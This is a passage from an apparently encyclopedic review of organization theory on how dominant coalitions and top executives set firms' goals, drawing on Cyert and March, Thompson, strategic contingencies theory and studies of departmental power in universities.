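# Dominant coalitions and top executives as the setters of a firm's goals

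## Firms as coalitions, and what it means to say a firm has goals

In organization theory, the dominant coalition is the set of people who together hold enough power to set an organization's direction. Theorists need the idea because a firm is a legal entity with property, contracts and staff, and has no wants of its own. Any aims evident in its conduct must have come from people who could steer its choices, even when we speak of what the company "wants". Research on who those people are and how much difference they make goes back to the early 1960s.

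### The textbook firm and the coalition

Economics textbooks mostly leave out the people who set a firm's goals. The textbook firm picks the output q that maximizes profit, which is revenue minus cost, R(q) − C(q). If wages rise, each extra unit costs more and the best q falls, regardless of who runs the firm. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, describe this as treating the firm as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with one coherent set of preferences, and they find the same assumption in most theories of business strategy. The assumption is convenient because it lets researchers model competition between two companies as a game between two players. Some writers also treated profit maximization as a standard of conduct. Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues (2018), in *Organizational Goals*, recall that economists of the 1970s and 1980s regarded departures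 from it as inefficient, if not immoral.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March wrote a sentence that later writers often quote: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They described the firm as a coalition whose members, including managers, workers and shareholders, have their own aims. Shareholders care mainly about profit. Top managers tend to care about growth, especially if they own little of the company, while operations managers care about productivity and product managers about quality. In this account, a typical business pursues targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit all at once, and Cyert and March did not assume that these targets were consistent.

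Members of a coalition secure each other's cooperation with what Cyert and March called side payments. These can be money, authority, personal treatment or commitments about policy, and the policy commitments matter most for the theory. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, gives the example of a business school dean who assembles a working majority of the faculty by promising to orient the school towards strategy and organizations rather than finance and accounting. The promise both rewards the dean's supporters and changes what the school will do. On this view, members set the coalition's goals in the course of agreeing on side payments, rather than agreeing on a goal first and then dividing the proceeds.

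The bargain never removes the conflict. Members settle for results that are good enough on each target, which the theory calls satisficing, and they attend to targets one at a time. A factory may run long steady batches in one quarter and rush special orders in the next without anyone having decided which matters more. March had already described the executive as a political broker in 1962. He and Cyert added that most managers seemed to spend more time and energy managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world. They based this on impression rather than measurement, though Gibbons finds that it fits many case studies of managers at work.

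Bargaining leaves open whose aims prevail. If output targets, sales targets and dividends are negotiated, they fall somewhere within the range the members would accept, which may be wide. Where they fall depends on who could hold out, who could readily be replaced, and who controlled information the others relied on. Game theorists divide a coalition's gains with a formula called the Shapley value, which gives each member the average of what that member adds across all the orders in which the members might have joined. Gibbons argues that it fits firms badly. It applies when members can write their decisions into contracts, so that only a fixed sum is left to share. Inside a firm they often cannot, and the policy promises they use in place of cash change the size of the sum. He judges that economists remain distinctly behind on coalitions. Organization theorists have made a similar complaint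 about their own field. Kotlar and colleagues cite Linda Argote and Henrich Greve, who observed in 2007 that work on how goals form inside firms was much less refined than work on firms as wholes. Research on dominant coalitions tries to explain whose aims win and why.

### Power, position and the meanings of "goal"

Power here means the ability to affect outcomes. Roughly, an executive has power over a decision if it would have gone differently had that executive wanted something else. Membership in the dominant coalition therefore depends on power, whatever titles the members hold.

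The top management team is defined by position and consists of the chief executive and the senior executives who share in major decisions. Studies draw its boundary differently, so one may count everyone above a certain rank and another only the executives who sit on the board. The team and the dominant coalition overlap but need not have the same members. A founding family with no management post may belong to the dominant coalition, and a senior vice-president whom nobody consults may not. Researchers often study the team anyway, because annual reports list its members.

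Other studies treat a subunit, meaning a department or division, as a single holder of power. This repeats the textbook simplification of treating a firm as a single actor, but one level down, since a sales department has factions too. Strategy is the pattern in a firm's large and hard-to-reverse choices, such as which markets to enter, what to build or buy, and how to compete.

Writers use "goal" for different things. Stated goals appear in mission statements, annual reports and speeches, and they do not always match what drives behaviour, as Charles Perrow pointed out in 1961. Individual goals are what particular members want. Some are private (pay, a career, loyalty to a family) and some come with the job. Greve, in *Structuring the situation*, stresses that organizational goals are assigned to people and so differ from goals people adopt for themselves. A production chief may press for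 lower unit costs out of conviction or because a bonus depends on them, and might press for something else after a transfer to sales.

Revealed goals are the goals an observer would infer from what an organization does, regardless of what its officers say it wants. Some philosophers, such as Christian List and Philip Pettit, defend talk of group goals because it often provides a simpler way to predict what members will do than a list of individual aims. Cyert and March's point still holds, because a goal can be useful for prediction even if a handful of people determine its content.

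### Three executives and three plans

Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances has $50 million to invest. It could build a large plant for its standard model, widen its product range, or refit its existing production lines. The forecasts below are invented for the example.

| Plan | Change in unit cost | Change in sales after five years | Yearly return on the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plant | −12% | +10% | 7% |
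| Wider range | +4% | +25% | 9% |
| Refit | −5% | +3% | 14% |

The chiefs of production, sales and finance all accept these numbers, but each judges the plans by a different column. The production chief cares about unit cost and ranks the plant first, then the refit, then the range. The sales chief ranks the range first, then the plant, then the refit. The finance chief looks at the return and ranks the refit first, then the range, then the plant.

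If the production chief wins, the company builds the plant, and an outside analyst writes that the firm's goal is low cost. If the sales chief wins, the analyst writes that its goal is growth. If the finance chief wins, the firm seems to put return on capital first. The people, the market and the forecasts are the same in all three cases, and only the balance of power differs.

A vote would not show that the company has a single goal. Production and sales prefer the plant to the refit, production and finance prefer the refit to the wider range, and sales and finance prefer the wider range to the plant. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of circular majority preference in 1785. If the chief executive puts two of the plans to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get their favourite plan, even though the three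 votes count equally. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* makes the strong general claim that, whatever the method of aggregation, a group's combined preferences may bear little or no similarity to those of any single member.

Side payments make it even harder to infer a firm's goals from its actions. The finance chief might back the wider range in return for a cap on inventories. Outsiders would then see expansion one year and thrift the next, and might conclude that management had changed its mind.

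The rule for reaching decisions matters as well, even when nobody bargains. Csaszar and Eklund isolate its effect. They begin with each member's utility for a project, a number for how much the member values it, and add a random error for misjudgement. A member with utility a then approves the project with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a)). They combine these probabilities according to the firm's rule, and work out what utility a single person would need in order to approve projects at the same rate. That number is a revealed goal in mathematical form. If two members with utilities a and b must both approve, their probabilities multiply, and the firm's apparent utility is

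u = −log(e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−a−b)),

which lies close to the smallest of a, b and a + b. If either member can approve alone, an arrangement known as polyarchy, the apparent utility lies close to the largest of those three quantities.

In their numerical example, one member values an outcome x at 5 + x, another values it at −5 + 3x, and they face a bet that pays +10 or −10 with equal odds. Each member alone is risk-neutral and would treat the bet as equal to its average payoff, zero. If both must approve, they treat the bet as a certain loss of 2.5 and need a 73 percent chance of winning to accept it. If one approval is enough, they treat it as a certain gain of 4.4 and need only an 11 percent chance. By the same arithmetic, the members acting alone would need 25 and 58 percent. An observer would call the first firm timid and the second reckless, although the same two risk-neutral people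 run both.

When people with opposed preferences must decide unanimously, the group appears to prefer moderate options. Csaszar and Eklund imagine an academic department in which one faction wants to hire theoreticians and the other empiricists. Only candidates near the middle have much chance, and the department approves even the most acceptable of them only about 20 percent of the time. Csaszar and Eklund suggest that a top management team divided between operations and marketing could behave the same way.

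These are results about a model, and the derived utilities have not yet been tested on real groups. The model also treats the members as equals; unequal power, such as a chief executive's veto, is left to later work. Marketing researchers who study joint purchases had tried to allow for inequality by averaging the members' utilities, with a larger power weight for members who have more influence over the decision, such as the parents when a family chooses a holiday. Csaszar and Eklund object that it is unclear what real decision procedure, if any, an average corresponds to. A decision rule that treats the three chiefs as equals therefore leaves out the contest between them, while a weighted average may misdescribe how they decide.

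### From observed strategy to inferred goals

Researchers who study real companies seldom observe goals. Most of them observe strategy (such as research spending, acquisitions or entry into new markets) or performance (such as return on assets). Kotlar and colleagues call the measurement of organizational goals a "still largely unresolved issue", and the difficulty is worst for operational goals, which researchers can learn about only from primary sources. A claim that the finance chief's aims have come to dominate a company is therefore an inference from what the company did.

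That inference can be wrong for several reasons. *Actors and preferences in international relations* (Frieden 1999), an essay about states, treats a "revealed preference" as a mixture of what an actor truly prefers, the actor's strategy and the constraints of the situation. The same applies to companies. If banks refuse to lend for a new plant, the appliance maker may choose the refit even if the production chief is in full control. A company may also act out of habit. *Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck 1983) argues that most organizational action is unreflective and that people afterwards supply the problems and goals that justify it. If the company refits its lines every five years because it always has, the refit reveals little about anyone's aims, and the reasons in the board minutes may have been added later.

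Asking insiders about a firm's goals is of limited help. Cyert and March expected managers to slant information to sway decisions, and expected colleagues to discount what they heard. The forecast of 25 percent more sales could itself be the sales chief's attempt to influence a decision. The evidence is also ambiguous, since a wider range fits a desire for growth and a patient pursuit of profit equally well.

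An observer can narrow down a firm's possible goals by following a series of decisions, especially ones where those goals would favour different plans. Cases where power changes hands while markets and finances stay much the same are even more useful. Performance is weaker evidence than strategy, because results also depend on rivals and luck. A company may widen its range to grow, then meet a recession and sell less than before. In a 2009 review of research on top executives, Sydney Finkelstein and colleagues wrote that "the gulf between executive characteristics and organizational outcomes is huge". A firm's unobserved goals are part of what lies between the two.

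Some researchers study who gains power. James Thompson, for example, proposed in 1967 that power tends to go to people who can cope with an organization's main uncertainties. Others study what powerful people choose, usually starting from Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason's 1984 theory that strategy partly reflects the experience and values of top executives. For the appliance maker, the first group would try to predict which of the three chiefs prevails, and the second would try to predict which plan a particular chief favours. Forecasting the company's choice requires both predictions, because the choice depends on which chief decides and what that chief wants.

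## How uncertainty decides who belongs to the dominant coalition

The American sociologist James Thompson argued that power goes to people who can cope with uncertainty. If he is right, the appliance maker's production chief would gain power when the machinery kept failing for reasons nobody else understood, and the sales chief would gain it when nobody else could tell what customers would want next year. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), Thompson warned that it is too simple to see an organization as the extension of one or a few people. A small group still sets the direction in his theory, but the organization's problems largely determine who is in the group.

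### From uncertainty to power

In Thompson's account, every complex organization has a technical core that does its main work, such as an assembly line or the treatment of patients in a hospital. The core runs best when nothing unexpected reaches it. An assembly line needs parts at a constant rate and a buyer for every unit, but suppliers fail and demand changes with the seasons. Managers therefore try to protect the core. They hold stocks of parts and finished goods (buffering), cut prices in slack months to even out demand (smoothing), and forecast the changes they cannot absorb. If these fail, they resort to rationing, for instance by deciding which customers must wait. Thompson called coping with uncertainty "the essence of the administrative process".

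Some uncertainty always gets through, and someone has to decide what to do about it without a rule to follow. Everyone else then depends on that person. Thompson treated power as the other side of dependence, so if a company cannot keep a difficult customer without one manager, that manager can ask for things in return. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists the book's propositions in their original wording. According to one of them, the terms such a manager obtains depend on how powerful the customer is and how well the manager can deal with it. Under a companion proposition, the company needs the manager less once it gains power over the customer.

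Only some decisions give people this leverage. Thompson sorted decisions by whether people know which actions produce which results, and whether they are clear about the results they want. A group lacks that clarity when its members disagree. MDWiki's *James D. Thompson* summarizes the strategy for each of the four combinations.

| | Desired outcomes clear and agreed | Desired outcomes unclear or disputed |
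|---|---|---|
| **Cause and effect known** | Computation: work out the answer | Compromise: bargain between groups |
| **Cause and effect uncertain** | Judgment: make the best educated guess | Inspiration: follow a leader, often in a crisis |

The appliance maker's $50 million decision calls for compromise, because the three chiefs accept the same forecasts but rank the plans differently. If they also did not know what each plan would achieve, they would be in the bottom right-hand cell.

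People who make decisions by computation have little power over a company. A scheduler who uses a formula can be replaced by anyone else who knows it, and a colleague can check the result. Judgment is harder to separate from the person who exercises it. If the chief chemist says that a coating will last ten years, and no test can confirm this sooner, the other executives must trust the chemist, find another one or guess. According to proposition 10.1, the dominant coalition should therefore be larger when an organization relies on judgment in more areas. According to proposition 10.2, an area should gain representatives in the coalition when its decisions shift from computation to judgment, and lose representatives when its decisions shift back.

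The prediction depends on conditions that the proposition leaves out. Expertise in an area that demands fine judgment gives someone little power if the area hardly matters to anyone else, or if the expert is easy to replace. Later researchers who tested the uncertainty idea on departments measured both how much a department mattered to others and how easily it could be replaced. The coalition also stays the same size if one versatile executive takes on all the new problems.

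### Looking for allies

People in what Thompson called highly discretionary jobs, where they must use their own judgment, also depend on others. A head of research needs money from finance and a factory willing to build prototypes. According to Proposition 9.8, such people try to keep their power at least equal to their dependence, and seek a coalition when they have too little power. Their allies may be colleagues or outsiders the organization cannot do without. For example, a purchasing manager on close terms with the only supplier of a vital part is hard to dismiss. People who stand for "precarious values", roughly aims without secure backing, enter coalitions as junior partners. Long-term research in a company short of cash would be an example of such an aim.

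Thompson expected people to avoid discretion when they think they know too little or think a mistake would be serious. An uncertainty can therefore last for a while without anyone taking charge of it, and power over it may go to whoever is willing to take the risk.

Since these alliances rest on dependence, changes in dependence threaten some of them and make others possible (9.9). For example, a company may depend heavily on its lawyers during a lawsuit and much less after it settles. The more sources of uncertainty an organization has, the more bases for power there are (9.10). Decentralizing adds more powerful positions but limits the organization's dependence on each, so a retailer with ten regional managers can survive trouble with one of them.

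According to Proposition 9.11, which bears most directly on where a firm's goals come from, an organization's politics move faster and its goals change more often when technology and markets change faster. A firm's goals could therefore change without any executive changing their mind, because different executives now hold power. *Organizational Adaptation Under Goal Multiplicity* (2025) describes the reverse influence. It argues that organizations that take on new goals, such as social objectives, may have to admit new members to the coalition and renegotiate the bargain among existing ones.

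Thompson used "coalition" in two senses. In proposition 9.8 it is an alliance that somebody sets out to form, while the members of the dominant coalition may never have agreed to form one. Pearce, Stevenson and Porter find in *Coalitions in the organizational context* that researchers have applied the concept inconsistently, often while mainly interested in something else.

### Size, conflict and the inner circle

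Two further propositions predict who belongs to the dominant coalition. The first is that the less perfect the core technology, the more likely the coalition is to include someone who represents it (10.1a). A hospital's coalition almost has to include doctors, for example, because they must adjust treatment to how each patient responds, while a cement works with a dependable kiln may have no engineer in its coalition. The second is that the more varied the organization's surroundings, the more specialists in dealing with them the coalition will include (10.1b).

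Thompson expected the potential for conflict to rise when members' areas depend on one another (10.3), when outside forces require them to compromise over the outcomes they want (10.4), and when they come from a greater variety of professions (10.5). Interdependence gives members more to disagree about, even though it also gives them a reason to cooperate. Two division heads who share no customers, staff or machines, for example, have little to argue over except the budget.

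Large coalitions also have trouble making decisions. If each member independently has an 80 percent chance of approving a plan and all must agree, three members would pass it 51 percent of the time and seven only 21 percent. Thompson predicted that where power is widely distributed, an inner circle emerges to conduct the coalition's business (10.6), and that without an effective one the organization is immobilized (10.7). Two or three people can look for a version of the plan that the others will accept, and the whole coalition can then ratify a compromise that it could not have worked out as a group (10.8).

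Proposition 10.9 states that when power in an organization is dispersed, the central figure is the person who can manage the coalition, who need not be the chief executive. Unlike the earlier steps, the proposition allows for someone to have power because only they can get the others to agree, even if they understand neither the technology nor the customers.

### A battery maker changes course

Suppose a company makes lead-acid batteries for forklift trucks. It follows a decades-old process set out in a manual, and several hundred dealers reorder at a steady rate. The only thing its managers cannot predict is the price of lead. The company then switches to solid-state batteries, which have a solid instead of the usual liquid between their terminals. Half the cells in each batch fail, and its chemists do not know why. It plans to sell to carmakers, electricity companies and makers of medical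 implants.

| Area | Before | After | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Computation | Judgment | Head of research joins |
| Markets | One, computation | Three, judgment | Three market heads join |
| Raw materials | Judgment about lead prices | Computation under fixed contracts | Purchasing chief leaves |
| Finance | Computation, with a regular bank loan | Judgment about wary investors | Finance chief joins |

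Including the president, who is a member throughout, the coalition grows from two people to six. Thompson's propositions give only the direction of change, and the exact number depends on details such as whether one manager could handle two markets.

The old members had little to disagree about except when to buy lead. In the new coalition, three market heads compete for the few good cells from a single pilot line, and the chemistry that suits implants may cost too much for cars. Carmakers press for low prices while implant makers insist on tests that slow the line, so the members have to compromise on the company's goals. They also trained in different fields, as chemists, financiers and specialists in three industries.

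Thompson would expect a few of the six to divide up the cells before the full group meets. If only the finance chief can get the market heads to agree, the finance chief becomes the central figure, and an outside analyst may soon infer that the company's goal is return on capital. The president could reduce the conflict by giving each market its own division and production line, but this would require more machinery. If the chemists discover why the cells fail and put the remedy in a manual, the head of research, who gained a seat because of the failures, may lose it.

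Some studies of coalition membership do not examine uncertainty directly. Pearce (1995), in *A Structural Analysis of Dominant Coalitions in Small Banks*, studied 125 executives and board members at seven banks and identified each bank's dominant coalition from the relations among them. Members differed from non-members in their orientation towards matters inside the bank. Board members' tenure relative to the chief executive's was not significantly related to membership. If outside uncertainty were the main route to power, we might have expected members to stand out for their attention to customers or regulators. This is only weak evidence against Thompson, however, because executives' attention is a poor guide to which problems they can solve.

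### Which propositions follow from which assumptions

Thompson rarely showed how his propositions followed from more basic claims. William Rushing and Mayer Zald, who edited a collection of his essays, judged that he was not a rigorous deductive theorist. In *Reducing Uncertainty*, Kamps and Pólos (1999) set out to supply the missing logic for the book's second chapter, on protecting the technical core. They translated its propositions into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some things of a kind, and used a computer to check every proof and show that the premises do not contradict each other.

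Their central premise is

SO(x, y) ∧ REVA(x, y) ∧ UC(y, z) → RED(x, z, y).

If an organization evaluates one of its parts by that part's technical rationality, and the part faces uncertainty, the organization tries to reduce that uncertainty for it. Three more premises are that an organization has only one technical core, that it evaluates the core by technical rationality, and that outside influences cause uncertainty.

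| Thompson's proposition | What Kamps and Pólos need to derive it |
|---|---|
| 2.1: seal off the core | The four premises above |
| 2.2: buffer the core; 2.4: anticipate and adapt | Two more premises: organizations have some control over outside influences on their parts, and they try to reduce the causes they can control |
| 2.3: smooth purchases and sales | The same six premises, applied to the parts of the environment that the organization can influence |
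| 2.5: ration when all else fails | Not derived |

Thompson's claim about rationing is hard to prove because his second chapter explains when organizations ration but not why. Kamps and Pólos think the explanation requires his later material on how the parts of an organization depend on each other. Their formal versions also simplify what he wrote. For example, Thompson wrote that organizations anticipate and adapt to changes they cannot buffer or smooth, but the formal version of proposition 2.4 drops that condition.

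The propositions also fail for what Kamps and Pólos call atomic organizations, which have no separate technical core. An example is a small workshop whose owner both makes the product and runs the business. Kamps and Pólos add a convention to the theory that treats such a firm as its own core, and they prove that the core then faces the same outside uncertainty as the firm. There is no separate layer of management to shield it. They suggest that this may help explain why small and new firms fail so often.

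The same premises imply that organizations try to reduce constraints in their environment, a result Thompson had not stated. Kamps and Pólos call these efforts negotiating. They cite research on how employers in the United States collectively shaped what counted as compliance with equal employment laws.

Kamps and Pólos's reconstruction does not cover the coalition chapters. Its ten basic concepts include organizations, their parts, uncertainty and control over outside influences, but not individuals or one member's power over another. It treats the organization as a single actor, a simplification that a theory of coalitions has to undo. The proofs therefore bear only on the first step of the argument, that organizations try to reduce uncertainty, and Kamps and Pólos largely assume that step. They call their central premise the engine of the theory and expect resistance to it from organizational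 ecologists, who emphasize which firms survive, and from institutional theorists, who reject rational-actor models.

### Child's objection and Thompson's reply

In the battery example, the new technology and markets simply arrive, but in a real company the old dominant coalition would have chosen them. The British organization theorist John Child made a more general version of this objection in 1972. Researchers had found statistical associations between organizations' structures and their circumstances, and had attributed them to economic constraints. Child replied that this explanation leaves out politics, because people with power choose the structure, much of the environment, and the standards for judging performance. He called this strategic choice.

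Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, grouped Thompson with theorists who see managers as adapting the organization to outside pressures, and Child with those who see managers as acting on their surroundings to suit their own purposes. When this distinction is applied to coalitions, Thompson's argument starts with uncertainty, which determines who has power and therefore who sets goals, while Child's starts with power, because the powerful help decide which uncertainties the organization will face.

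The purchasing chief, for instance, is one of the two members of the battery maker's old coalition and stands to lose that seat. On Child's view, this gives the chief a good reason to block solid-state batteries. If the chief succeeds, the uncertainties that would have brought five new members into the coalition never arise.

A coalition may also decide which uncertainties matter. If the president judges the company by cost per battery, the price of lead looks like the main threat and the purchasing chief seems indispensable. If growth is the measure instead, the same price swings look minor and the company seems to need people who understand new markets. Notes at Managing Research Library, drawing on 1985 work by Linda Smircich, describe a more radical view, that managers create the environment they then interpret. This goes too far if it means that managers have no independent facts to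 get wrong, since half the solid-state cells would fail whatever the board believed. But a coalition can overlook a problem for years, especially if recognizing it would bring rivals into the coalition.

Thompson's propositions are a good reply to the charge that he took the environment as given. In them, managers keep alternative suppliers so that none becomes too powerful, bring outsiders into the organization's decisions, and extend its boundaries to take in activities on which it would otherwise depend. He and William McEwen had already described goal-setting in a 1958 article as partly a question of what society can be persuaded to support. Talking About Organizations (2022), a podcast about classic works, emphasizes his view that administration is a continuing effort to align people's perspectives and the organization's activities. Astley and Van de Ven's classification fits his chapter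 on the technical core better than the rest of the book.

The two accounts are also compatible if we follow a company over time. This year's coalition chooses a market, which brings problems the coalition did not select. The people who can solve those problems gain power and have a say in next year's choice. Existing members may slow this shift in power. Thompson observed in proposition 9.12 that organizations limit their ability to adapt when they give away future control over resources to solve a present problem, as the battery maker would if it guaranteed the purchasing department's budget for ten years.

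His reply is weaker on who defines the uncertainties that count. A coalition that worries about the wrong thing suffers only if the bad results show up and customers can go elsewhere. In a protected market, the battery maker's president could treat lead as the main problem for a very long time. *Strategic Choice Versus Environmental Determinism* (1998) generally supports Child's position, but it lists factors that restrict managers' choices, including regulation, the stage of an industry's life cycle and the organization's size. Whittington (1988), in *Environmental Structure and Theories of Strategic Choice*, adds that removing outside constraints does not guarantee real choice, because internal mechanisms may still determine what people do. The purchasing chief, for example, might defend the focus on lead out of habit rather than to keep a seat in the coalition.

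Events that a coalition did not choose are a fairer test of Thompson's idea. For example, a government might ban lead in batteries. If the head of research then gains a say in the company's direction despite the purchasing chief's resistance, power has shifted with uncertainty, as Thompson predicted. If the president and the purchasing chief stay in control and hire chemists to work under them, the company's dependence on expertise was not enough to bring the experts into the coalition.

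## Why some departments hold more power than others

The French sociologist Michel Crozier studied France's tobacco monopoly and found that its maintenance engineers had far more power than their official position gave them. Machine breakdowns were the only serious uncertainty in the factories, and nobody else knew how to repair the machines. To keep it that way, the engineers removed papers from the files that would have made their work more predictable, and they withheld what they knew from the machine operators and other engineers. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), Crozier suggested that power goes to people who control areas of uncertainty. Thompson's propositions start from much the same idea. Researchers at the University of Alberta then turned it into a testable theory about departments.

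### Three conditions for power

The British researcher David Hickson met Crozier's idea in a footnote to an American textbook. As Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, he proposed it to four colleagues in Alberta, where he had gone in 1968 to set up a research team. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) traced a department's power to the division of labour. Once a firm divides up its work, each department relies on what other departments do, and some of that is uncertain. A strategic contingency is an uncertainty on which other departments' work depends, so whoever handles it gains power. Hickson and his colleagues expected that controlling strategic contingencies would require a combination of three conditions.

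One condition for power is coping with uncertainty, which a department can do in three ways. Suppose an appliance maker's orders swing widely from month to month. The sales department could prevent the swings by signing retailers to yearly contracts. It could provide information by forecasting a slump early enough for the factory to plan around it. Or it could absorb the slump by finding other buyers for the unsold stock. In each case the factory runs more steadily than it otherwise would. Facing uncertainty without coping with it does not give a department power. If the sales department misjudges orders every year, the production managers will learn to ignore it.

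Another condition is non-substitutability, which means that nobody else can do the job at a comparable cost. A sales department with excellent forecasts has little power if a consultant sells equally good ones. Routine also makes a department easier to replace. The tobacco company could have weakened its engineers by using preventive maintenance to make breakdowns rarer.

The remaining condition is centrality, which has two parts. Pervasiveness is the number of other departments that a department's work connects to. Immediacy is how quickly the firm's main work would stop if the department stopped. A finance department is pervasive because every manager has a budget, but the factory could run for weeks without budget reports. A small office that orders parts may deal with only two departments, yet the factory could halt within days if that office stopped working.

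The theory does not specify how the conditions combine. If they multiply, a department that scores zero on any one of them has no power. If they add, a department that forecasts very well would keep some power even if anyone could replace it. The claim that uncertainty alone confers no power fits multiplication better, but researchers who rank the conditions by their separate contributions are in effect adding them.

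Theorists also disagree about whether to look for dependence between pairs of departments, as the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 theory of power would suggest. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, argued that a department's power comes from its place in the whole flow of work, and their findings supported this. For instance, the parts office may have little that the sales department wants in a direct exchange, but sales still depends on it because the factory cannot fill orders without parts.

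### Breweries, packaging plants and industrial firms

The Alberta team tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories. They chose these businesses because all had the same easily understood departments and so were simple to compare. They used several methods to collect data on power and its supposed causes. Hinings and colleagues reported in 1974 that all the conditions were related to power. Coping with uncertainty mattered most, followed by immediacy, non-substitutability and pervasiveness. A department whose absence would quickly stop the work therefore tended to have more power than one with many connections.

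The project took 22 months, and Hickson later described its results as clear and easy to explain. He thought the theory had caught on because it put intuitively obvious ideas into a usable form. In 1977 Louis Pondy, another organization theorist, objected that researchers in this tradition defined power as a relation, in which one party prevails over another on some issue, but then added it up across parties and issues, which made it look like something a department owned. A department that always wins on prices and always loses on hiring could get the same score as one that wins half its disputes on both.

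In a larger survey, published in 1970, the American sociologist Charles Perrow asked people to judge which departments held power. *Power within organizations*, an essay on his study, describes a sample of 2,633 people in twelve manufacturing firms, each with at least 1,000 employees. They judged sales the most powerful department in ten of the twelve firms. Production usually came second and finance third, while research and development was almost always last.

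Perrow attributed the result to the sales department's position between the firm and its customers. Sales managers could make the most of the company's existing products or press for different ones. They also had little invested in equipment, so they had less to lose from a change of direction than the factory did. This explanation works less well for firms where design and production were full of unsolved problems. Perrow had expected sales to have little advantage in those firms and researchers to have more, as strategic contingencies theory would also predict. However, the research departments remained weak.

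Perrow's answer was that departments that have gained power can influence where the uncertainty lies. He thought that over ten or fifteen years they could maintain a fiction of uncertainty or "steer the organization into areas where the uncertainty will be in their hands". A powerful sales department, for example, might favour products that change with fashion over products that need new chemistry. If Perrow is right, a survey at a single date can find that powerful departments handle the main uncertainties even when their power came first. His own survey cannot show whether this happened, since it did not follow the twelve firms over time.

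### Grants and budgets at the University of Illinois

In the version of the theory developed by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, two American organization theorists, a department gains power by bringing in resources the organization badly needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. The two versions largely agree, since a resource that may not arrive is also an uncertainty. Universities were a convenient place to test the idea because their departments compete for money that researchers can count. *Some Theoretical Implications of Power, Resource Allocation, and Theories of Action* (Bell, 1985) compares the main studies.

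At the University of Illinois, Pfeffer and Salancik asked the heads of 29 departments to rate every department's power, including their own, on an eight-point scale. They defined power as the ability to bring decisions closer to what the department wanted. As a check, they counted each department's seats on 13 committees, including the university's research board and budget committee. The ratings had a correlation of .61 with the total number of seats. Committee seats are an imperfect check because they give a department some power as well as reflecting the power it already has.

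Outside grants and contracts were the best predictor of power. The share of a department's faculty paid from such money correlated .76 with its power rating, compared with .66 for its national rank and only .14 for the amount of undergraduate teaching. Yet the heads had ranked grants only fourth among departments' contributions to the university, behind graduate students, prestige and undergraduates. Bell suggests that grants helped departments by paying for fellowships that attracted graduate students and by bringing in overhead, a contribution to general costs that could benefit the rest of the university. Non-substitutability may also explain part of the gap, since nearly every department can teach undergraduates but few can win large grants.

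Pfeffer and Salancik then examined how the university divided its general funds over 13 years. Both a department's teaching workload and its number of committee seats predicted its share. Among departments with equal workloads, those with more seats therefore tended to receive more money.

They also studied four smaller resources the university handed out. The department heads ranked seven resources by how critical and how scarce they were, with lower numbers meaning more critical or scarcer. The figures in the last column below control for objective criteria and each department's national rank.

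| Resource | Criticality | Scarcity | Correlation with power rating | Correlation after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate fellowships | 2.46 | 2.45 | .58 | .26 |
| Research board grants | 3.00 | 3.20 | .56 | .32 |
| Summer faculty fellowships | 5.36 | 4.37 | .15 | −.52 |
| Appointments to the Center for Advanced Study | 5.75 | 3.89 | .36 | .00 |

Powerful departments did best at getting the resources that the heads thought most critical and scarce, as Pfeffer and Salancik had predicted. But the controls roughly halve the two largest correlations, and a correlation of .32 accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between departments. Powerful departments even received fewer summer fellowships than their merits would suggest, perhaps because their grants already paid for summer research. The results look much stronger when power is measured by seats on the research board.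 The correlation with graduate fellowships is then .90, even after the controls. But the board made some of these awards itself, so this correlation partly reflects board members favoring their own departments.

### Scarcity and other universities

In *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, Hills and Mahoney (1978) tested whether power matters more when money is short. They followed 30 departments and schools at the University of Minnesota from 1964 to 1975, and treated 1971 to 1974 as the lean years. Because outside formulas fixed much of the budget, they looked only at the increases that administrators could decide themselves.

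In the good years, a unit's previous budget and its workload best predicted its budget increase. In the lean years, workload no longer had a reliable effect, and the best predictor was whether the unit had an advisory board of outsiders. The standardized coefficient for having a board, which puts different predictors on a common scale, rose from .14 in the good years to .41 in the lean years. Hills and Mahoney concluded that coalition politics is easiest to see when resources are scarce.

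The conclusion depends heavily on the advisory board measure, because the other two measures of power did not produce the expected results. Units with more seats on university committees received slightly smaller increases in the good years, and the seats made no reliable difference in the lean years. The third measure was the university's contribution to a unit's grants. Bell objects that this measures what the university gave the unit, while the theory concerns what the unit gives the university. Outside supporters may still be a source of power, but committee seats did not have the same effect in Minnesota as in Illinois.

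Pfeffer and Moore repeated the Illinois study in 1980 on two University of California campuses. Grants again predicted departmental power, and so did student enrolment. Committee seats predicted a department's share of the budget even after they allowed for enrolment and how far scholars in its field agreed on theory and method. Power had stronger effects on the campus where money was scarcer, which supports Hills and Mahoney without relying on advisory boards. At Stanford in 1981, Ellen Chaffee found that power influenced the budgets of 38 departments over ten years, though less than at Illinois. Stanford's provost judged budget requests against explicit criteria. Bell points out that the provost and his staff had needed power to get those criteria accepted.

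Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, surveyed and interviewed 54 administrators at five universities. She tested a modified theory in which a department's control of strategic contingencies affects how strongly the three conditions are linked to its power. Under this theory, a computing department might cope well with an important uncertainty but gain little power if a central office decided when it could act. Her evidence only partly supported the theory. In an earlier study, she and Richard Scamell had found that the strength of the relations also varied between types of organization.

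### How power outlasts its cause

Thompson had expected power to move when an organization's problems change. In their 1977 article *Who Gets Power*, Salancik and Pfeffer saw this as a benefit of office politics, arguing that political power is one of the few mechanisms that align an organization with its own reality. When a company runs short of cash, for instance, its managers have to listen to whoever can persuade the banks to lend, even if that person has little formal rank. They contrasted political power with what they called the cleaner forms of power, including authority, regulations, centralized control and management information systems, which tend to hide changes in the environment from the people in charge.

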